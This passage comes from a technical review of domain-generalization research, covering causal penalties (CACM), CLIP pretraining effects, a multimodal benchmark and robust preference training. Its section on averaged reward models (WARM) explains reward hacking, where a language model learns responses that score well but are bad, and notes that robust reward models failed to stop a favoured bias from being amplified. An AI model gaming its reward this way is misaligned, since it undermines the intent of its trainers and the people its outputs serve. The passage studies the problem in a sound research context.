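Using the wrong penalty was sometimes worse than using none. On the clothing task, the marginal penalty made predictions change more when the experimenters swapped positive and negative adjectives. On MultiNLI, whose annotators wrote sentences to fit a given label, the conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the marginal penalty did not. Even the right penalty failed when it was too strong, because the network then gave every input the same label.

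Neither condition guarantees the goal. A predictor can meet it on average while individual predictions still change with $Z$.

### A method that takes its penalty from the causal graph

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) extended this reasoning to several attributes at once. They proved that no single independence condition is valid for every way an attribute can relate to the label. A method with one built-in condition must therefore fail on some datasets, which helps explain why alignment methods and invariance penalties win on some benchmarks and lose on others.

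Their method, CACM, asks the user how each attribute relates to the label and then chooses the condition:

1. If the attribute is unrelated to the label, like the rotation of a digit, the features must have the same distribution for all its values.
2. If the label causes the attribute, like the color in Colored MNIST, the comparison must stay within each label.
3. If a common cause links them, the comparison must not be restricted by label. (This changes if the label causes the useful features, as in the film reviews.)
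4. If selection links them, the comparison must again stay within each label.

When the useful features also vary between domains, every comparison must use data from only one domain. CACM adds the penalties for all the attributes to the usual training loss.

Kaur and colleagues tested CACM against ERM and 14 other methods on datasets where one or two attributes change. One of these, Small NORB, contains photographs of toys in five categories. In training, lighting is linked to the category, and the camera angle varies independently. The table gives accuracy in percent, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds.

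| Dataset and what changes | ERM | Best other method | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, color | 30.9 | 50.0 | 70.4 |
| Digits, rotation | 61.9 | 62.5 | 62.4 |
| Digits, both | 25.2 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| Toys, lighting | 65.5 | 66.7 | 85.4 |
| Toys, camera angle | 78.6 | 80.4 | 80.5 |
| Toys, both | 64.0 | 64.2 | 69.6 |
| Waterbirds, background | 66.0 | 78.5 | 84.5 |
| Waterbirds, background and weather | 37.0 | 64.7 | 70.5 |

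CACM wins clearly wherever an attribute is linked to the label. Where the attribute varies independently, CACM uses the same condition as CORAL and DANN and has no clear advantage.

Much of CACM's win may come from extra information. On the digits and toys, CACM received the color or lighting of every training image, while the other methods received only domain labels. With the same color labels, ERM would also learn to use shape if the groups were balanced. The results for all methods also depend on tuning with data that resembles the test domain.

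The Waterbirds baselines also look weak. Group DRO scored 70.4% with the exact groups provided, compared with 91.4% when Sagawa and colleagues ran it. Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% by carefully tuning ERM, slightly above CACM's 84.5%. The training procedures differ, but CACM's lead here is not good evidence that a causal penalty beats simpler uses of the same labels.

In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues gave the other methods domains based on the attributes. On an artificial dataset, the best of these methods reached 75.0%, compared with 89.3% for CACM. On Waterbirds with changing weather, some methods improved and others got worse, and the best reached 57.7%. This experiment tests whether attribute labels help the other methods' penalties, but not whether balancing the data across combinations of label and attribute would be enough.

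Comparing conditions on the toys isolates the benefit of causal knowledge better, because every version has the same labels. When lighting changed, accuracy was 72.7% with the marginal condition, 76.2% when the comparison stayed within each domain, 79.7% within each label, and 85.4% within both. Matching on domain as well as label helps here because the domains contain different toys. On the digits, where each domain has the same mix of shapes, it added less than a point.

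All the wrong conditions still beat ERM's 65.5% here, so a wrong causal belief can appear to help modestly after tuning on test-like data. The error became obvious when Kaur and colleagues increased the penalty weight, because accuracy fell below 40% with a wrong condition but stayed steady with the right one. When two attributes changed and the experimenters swapped the attributes' roles, CACM scored 65.1%, close to ERM.

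### When the correct answer depends on the domain

The methods so far train one classifier to work in every domain. Zhu and colleagues study posterior drift, where the correct label for the same input differs between domains. For example, two people may read the same sentence and disagree about whether it is positive. No classifier that receives only the sentence can match both labels, whatever its training objective.

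Their remedy is to give the classifier a description $m$ of the domain, both in training and at test time. If the domain is a person who labels sentences, $m$ could be that person's age, region and education. Training is still ERM, but the network computes $f(x, m)$ instead of $f(x)$.

Zhu and colleagues proved a minimum gain. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely label and the runner-up, given the input and the description. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance that the best answers for the same input differ between two randomly drawn descriptions. With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, the error rates satisfy

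$$R_{\text{pooled}} - R_{\text{informed}} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{2}.$$

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, who prefer opposite labels for 40% of sentences. Each type chooses its preferred label 90% of the time, so $\gamma = 0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$. Two random annotators are of different types half the time, so $\epsilon = 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The guaranteed gain is therefore 8 points. The actual gain is 16 points, because on the disputed sentences the pooled classifier is wrong 50% of the time and the informed one only 10%.

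If one classifier is best in every domain, a description of the domain can't lower the best possible error. It may still help a classifier too simple to find that solution. On PACS, which fits this case, adding a short description such as "a pencil sketch" to features from a frozen network raised accuracy by at most 2.7 points on average.

The gain was much larger on a dataset of sentences with five sentiment levels, where annotators disagreed about 40% of the time. Pooled ERM reached 49.1%, and IRM, group DRO and CORAL did no better. ERM with a profile of each annotator reached 90.5%. An earlier method that learns a representation of each annotator reached 64.6% with the same language model.

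The 41-point gain should be interpreted with some caution because the profile lists a dozen facts, including age, income, politics and living situation, which together may almost identify a person. If the same people labeled both training and test sentences, the network could have learned their individual labeling habits, and the result would not measure performance on new annotators.

The experiment on Amazon reviews avoids this problem because all 1,334 test reviewers are new. The model predicts a review's star rating, and the description is 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% to 73.4% on average, and from 55.1% to 56.4% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. The average gain is about as large as the pooled model's margin of error, 1.1 points. The gain may be small because writing style reveals little about how generously someone rates,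 or because the reviewers differ less than the annotators do.

A description of the domain helps only if the training domains show how it relates to the labels, and if that relation holds in new domains. A user can check the first condition by holding out whole training domains. If the informed classifier does no better on them than the pooled one, the description is probably useless or there are too few domains to learn from. The second condition is harder to check. On Colored MNIST, a classifier given the information that the colors were reversed could reverse the color rule and beat the best shape rule by 15 points. But it would have to learn to do this from two training domains in which color usually agrees with the label.

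## Do the wins persist with large pretrained models?

Weight averaging still beats ERM when training starts from a large pretrained model, but CORAL's small lead disappears. The largest gains now come from methods that keep a network close to its pretrained state. Those gains depend on what the pretraining data contained and shrink a lot against a stronger ERM baseline.

Most of the comparisons so far used small networks or a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Newer work usually starts from CLIP, which was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images. CLIP can classify a picture without further training. It turns the picture into a vector, turns one sentence per class (such as "a photo of a dog") into a vector too, and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

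### How well pretraining already matched the test images

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, used the same comparison to measure how much pretraining had already done. For each test image $I$ and the sentence $T$ that names its correct class, they computed

$$\text{score}(I, T) = \frac{\langle f_I(I),\, f_T(T)\rangle}{\|f_I(I)\|\,\|f_T(T)\|},$$

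where $f_I$ and $f_T$ are CLIP's image and text networks before any fine-tuning. They call this the alignment score, but it has nothing to do with aligning features across domains.

The score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning very well, with accuracy close to zero for some of the lowest scores and nearly perfect for high ones. A simpler measure, the similarity between a test image and its nearest neighbor among 400 million pretraining images, predicted accuracy much less well. So having a similar picture in the pretraining data isn't enough, and CLIP must also have learned to connect such pictures with the right words.

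Teterwak and colleagues then divided the five non-digit DomainBed datasets by score. They discarded images below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often contain the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21, where the accuracy of fine-tuned models starts to rise clearly. The split is somewhat circular, because they chose the threshold using the kind of result the split is meant to explain.

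The table gives percent accuracy on the held-out domain, averaged over the five datasets. All methods trained on the complete training domains. MIRO keeps the network's internal features close to CLIP's. CLIPood averages the fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones and uses CLIP's text network in its loss. The network in the last row also trained on images from the held-out domain.

| Method | Well-matched images | Poorly matched images | All images |
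|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 | 71.5 |
| ERM | 71.1 | 47.0 | 65.5 |
| CORAL | 70.6 | 45.8 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 78.6 | 51.1 | 72.2 |
| Moving average of weights | 79.8 | 53.0 | 73.6 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 | 75.0 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 | 78.1 |
| MIRO with moving average | 84.1 | 57.2 | 77.7 |
| Trained on the test domain too | 91.0 | 75.8 | 86.8 |

The moving average leads ERM by 8.1 points on all images, compared with about two points in the ResNet-50 experiments. Its lead is 8.7 points on well-matched images and 6.0 on poorly matched ones, while CORAL trails ERM on both.

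Every method does much worse on the poorly matched images. The labeled object in these images is often small, such as a car in a photograph of historic buildings, and even the network trained on the test domain loses 15 points. CLIPood loses almost 28 points, so the difficulty of the images explains only part of its drop.

Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly exploit pretrained features and fail to learn new ones that generalize. Their table only partly supports this. CLIPood improves on CLIP before fine-tuning by 9.0 points on poorly matched images and 5.7 on well-matched ones, so it does learn something useful where pretraining was weak. However, it removes a smaller share of CLIP's errors on the poorly matched images (17%) than on the well-matched ones (27%).

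The results on the wildlife camera dataset most strongly support their conclusion. On its poorly matched photographs, the best method reaches 24.9%, while the network that also trained on the test cameras reaches 83.2%. The animals are therefore recognizable, but no method in the table learns to recognize them well from the other cameras alone.

### How much of the gain comes from a weak ERM baseline?

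ERM's result in this comparison looks suspiciously low. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered CLIP's average accuracy from 71.5% to 65.5%, and its accuracy on PACS from 97.0% to 85.2%. CLIP without any fine-tuning beat ERM on every dataset except the wildlife camera one. Teterwak and colleagues gave each method the settings its designers recommended, instead of tuning all methods equally.

In *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization*, Ding, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran ERM on the same five datasets with a CLIP network of the same design. The two studies are compared below.

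| | Teterwak and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 75.6 |
| CLIPood | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| CLIPood's lead over ERM | 12.6 | 2.6 |

(The CLIPood average for Ding and colleagues is recalculated from their five dataset scores, because the 78.6 they print doesn't match those scores.)

CLIPood scores almost the same in both studies, and the starting models are about equally good, but ERM's scores differ by ten points. The most likely reason is different training settings. A large learning rate or a long run can destroy useful pretrained features, and methods that keep the network near its starting point limit this damage. So about ten points of CLIPood's apparent advantage may come from preventing damage that tuning ERM could also have prevented.

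The same doubt applies to the moving average. Its 8.1-point lead shows that averaging works with CLIP, but averaging would probably add less to a well-tuned run.

### Merging networks that start from CLIP

Ding and colleagues propose HAM, which trains one copy of CLIP's image network per training domain and merges the copies. Unlike the data-free merging in SCORE, it can use all the training data, so ERM is a direct competitor. The procedure has four steps:

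1. While a copy trains on its own domain, it also receives images from the other domains on which it is already confident. The threshold is its average confidence on its own images.
2. A penalty discourages each copy from changing its weights in the opposite direction to the average change over all copies.
3. Each copy's weights are averaged along its training run, with more weight on the early and late steps.
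4. HAM drops the smallest changes from the pretrained weights, averages the remaining changes over the copies, and adds the result back to CLIP.

HAM averages 79.0% over the five datasets, compared with 75.6% for ERM and 78.5% for the best earlier method. Its lead over ERM is therefore 3.4 points. The paper's text gives this lead as 4.7 points, but according to the results table, that is the lead over IRM.

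Most of that lead seems to come from sharing data rather than from merging specialists. When each copy trained only on its own domain, HAM reached 54.8% on the wildlife cameras, almost five points below ERM. With images from other domains included, it reached 61.4%. A plain average of the copies, without the direction penalty or the special merging step, reached 60.0%. On Office-Home, though, merging beat ERM even without shared images, 85.9% to 83.2%.

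Ding and colleagues did not compare HAM with an averaged ERM run, the obvious competitor. Among the older methods in their table, IRM averages 74.3% and an alignment method based on maximum mean discrepancy averages 75.5%, both slightly below ERM. Those figures come from earlier papers, so the tuning may differ, but they give no sign that a larger starting model makes invariance penalties or feature alignment more useful.

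### When the test style was already in the pretraining data

Holding out sketches during fine-tuning tests generalization to a new domain only if the network hasn't already been trained on sketches, and CLIP's pretraining data includes them. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by training CLIP from scratch without such images.

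They labeled 19,000 web images by hand as natural, as renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or as ambiguous. They trained classifiers on these labels and ran them on about 200 million images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web pictures. At thresholds that gave 98% precision on validation data, the classifiers labeled 57 million images as natural and 16 million as renditions. So renditions make up at least 7.9% of the collection, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

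The table compares copies of the same CLIP network, each trained on a different set of 57 million images. The test sets are standard datasets with pictures of the wrong type removed, and the scores are percent accuracy without fine-tuning.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| Only natural images | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0 | 39.6 |
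| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

Accuracy on renditions falls by more than half when the training data contains none. The last row is a better test of this than the random sample alone, because the natural set also lacks the random sample's many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point. The ratio between the natural-only model and the random-sample model stayed similar from 4 million to 57 million images, so more data of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

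An earlier study removed near-duplicates of test images from CLIP's training data and found that CLIP still generalized well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of that cleaned dataset, around 11 million images, were still renditions, so removing copies of the test sketches had not made sketches a new domain for CLIP.

Because of this contamination, a method can win on PACS, Office-Home or DomainNet by preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining, whether or not it learns anything general from the training domains. The contamination does not directly favor ERM or its competitors, since they all start from the same CLIP weights. On the well-matched images from PACS and VLCS, CLIP without fine-tuning beat every fine-tuned method in the comparison by Teterwak and colleagues. Winning this way assumes that the pretraining data cover the test domain. That can be a very good assumption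 in practice, but the benchmark was designed to test a different one.

### The 2026 multimodal benchmark

The May 2026 multimodal benchmark by Dong and colleagues includes tasks that web images cover less well. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten randomly drawn ones, selected the best by training-domain validation, and retrained it with two more random seeds.

The table gives the accuracy of ERM and of the best other method when the networks received all available inputs. The action task uses video, sound and optical flow, which records how things move between frames. The motor-fault task uses vibration and sound, and the sentiment task uses video, sound and text.

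| Task | What differs between domains | ERM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | The kitchen | 63.0 | 68.1 (SimMMDG) |
| Everyday actions | Performed by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 67.9 | 71.4 (CMRF) |
| Motor faults | Operating conditions | 69.9 | 78.2 (MOOSA) |
| Sentiment | The dataset, one of them Chinese | 65.6 | 66.6 (MOOSA) |

SimMMDG separates features shared by all modalities from those specific to one. CMRF looks for flat minima across the modalities. MOOSA adds training tasks that need no labels, such as predicting one modality's features from another's and solving jigsaw puzzles.

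Picking the best of eight methods after seeing the test results exaggerates what a user could expect, so it is fairer to check whether any single method beats ERM throughout. Three of the eight, MOOSA, CMRF and JAT (which uses adversarial alignment like DANN), have higher average accuracy than ERM on all four tasks and with every pair of action inputs. MOOSA's lead ranges from 1.0 to 8.3 points. These results favor specialized methods more than DomainBed's do, although most of the networks are small by current standards and the one for motor faults has only four layers.

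Dong and colleagues also tested large pretrained models without training them on the tasks. On everyday actions, the largest CLIP model reached 91.1%, compared with 71.0% for the best specialized method using video and sound. A network trained on the test domain reached 92.8%. Much of CLIP's gain over the specialized method was on cartoons, where it scored 83.9% and the specialized method 54.8%. We would expect this from the LAION experiments, since web data contain many cartoons.

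The order reversed on kitchen actions, where ERM with video and sound reached 59.8%, the best version of Qwen2.5-VL (a model that takes images and text) reached 39.7%, and CLIP reached 33.0%. Pretraining can therefore make the choice of method almost irrelevant for a change of visual style, but ordinary training and some specialized methods can still help a lot on narrow tasks seen from an unusual viewpoint.

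### Averaged reward models

Weight averaging has also carried over to language models, in the reward models that help train them. A reward model gives a score $r(x, y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. It learns from pairs in which a labeler preferred response $y^+$ to $y^-$, by minimizing

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then changes the language model so that its responses get higher scores. As it changes, its responses look less and less like those in the preference data, so the reward model faces a growing distribution shift. The language model may end up with responses that score well but are bad, which is called reward hacking.

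In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) applied DiWA's recipe to this problem by averaging the weights of several separately trained reward models. They also started the runs from different checkpoints of an earlier training stage to make the models more varied.

In this summarization task, the training pairs contained summaries by variants of GPT-3, while the 92,000 test pairs contained summaries by PaLM models, a different family. Averaging two reward models improved accuracy on the test pairs by less than one percentage point. Averaging had a much larger effect on reinforcement learning, where a language model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model.

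That result has two limitations. The large PaLM model that judged the outputs had also labeled the training pairs, so the win rate measures agreement with that model and not directly with people. The competing ensemble, which averages scores instead of weights, had only two members because larger ensembles need more computing resources. However, averaging the weights of just two reward models also beat this ensemble in reinforcement learning, so the advantage does not come only from having more models.

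Ramé and colleagues offer a reason why averaged weights might beat averaged scores. Suppose a run learns to use feature $j$ with probability $p_j$, and let $s_j$ be the feature's strength. In a simplified two-layer network with very many runs, the score for an input with label $y = \pm 1$ approaches

$$y\sum_j p_j\, s_j \;\text{ for averaged scores,} \qquad y\sum_j p_j^2\, s_j \;\text{ for averaged weights.}$$

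The square appears because one layer has to extract the feature and the next has to use it, and averaging weakens both. If two features are equally strong but one is learned in 90% of runs and the other in 10%, averaging scores gives the common feature 9 times the influence of the rare one, while averaging weights gives it 81 times. Features that fit individual mislabeled examples tend to differ between runs, so averaging the weights weakens them. In an experiment with 25% of the preference labels swapped, the weight-averaged model fit fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did.

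A feature that every run learns has $p_j = 1$ and keeps its full influence, as in the colored-digit failure. For example, Ramé and colleagues note that if every reward model relies on summary length, their average will too. They suggest invariance penalties or retraining the last layer as possible remedies. Consistent with this, *Alignment Tampering* (2026) found that neither WARM nor two other robust reward models stopped reinforcement learning from amplifying a bias that the reward models favored.

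### Group-robust preference training

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, adapted group DRO to language models. They used training methods that learn directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. One of these, identity preference optimization (IPO), compares how much training has raised the probability of the preferred response $y^+$ and of the rejected response $y^-$:

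$$h = \ln\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference training. IPO pushes $h$ toward a fixed target $1/(2\beta)$, where a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The group-robust version minimizes the loss of the worst group:

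$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathbb{E}_g\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

Training raises the weight of groups with high losses, as in group DRO. The prompt also includes the group's name, so the model can give different answers to different groups.

The main experiment used survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the most popular answer in a country and the rejected one was another answer chosen at random. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and compared group-robust IPO with plain IPO over five random seeds. The robust version had a lower loss and higher accuracy for the country with the worst results, and its losses differed less across the five countries.

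This experiment has no unseen domain, because the same five countries appear in training and testing. It also leaves out group balancing, the simple baseline that did so well on images. Ramesh and colleagues did include such a baseline in their tests on artificial data, where they weighted each example by the inverse of its group's size. The robust methods beat it when the groups differed in difficulty as well as size.

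Balancing might not have helped with the survey either. The second and fifth groups had the worst results. If the numbering follows the order the paper lists the countries in, these are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 questions, while China has only 309. Balancing by size would then have lowered Japan's weight, although Japan was among the groups that needed more weight. Ramesh and colleagues expect their method to have no significant advantage over ordinary preference training when groups are equally large and equally difficult.

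*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* addresses a shift closer to domain generalization, in which test prompts differ from those used in fine-tuning. It develops robust versions of both reward-based training and direct preference optimization, a close relative of IPO, and proves that the algorithms converge, meaning that training reaches a solution of the robust problem. Whether that solution beats ordinary training on new prompts depends on whether the shifts the designer chose to guard against include the one that occurs.
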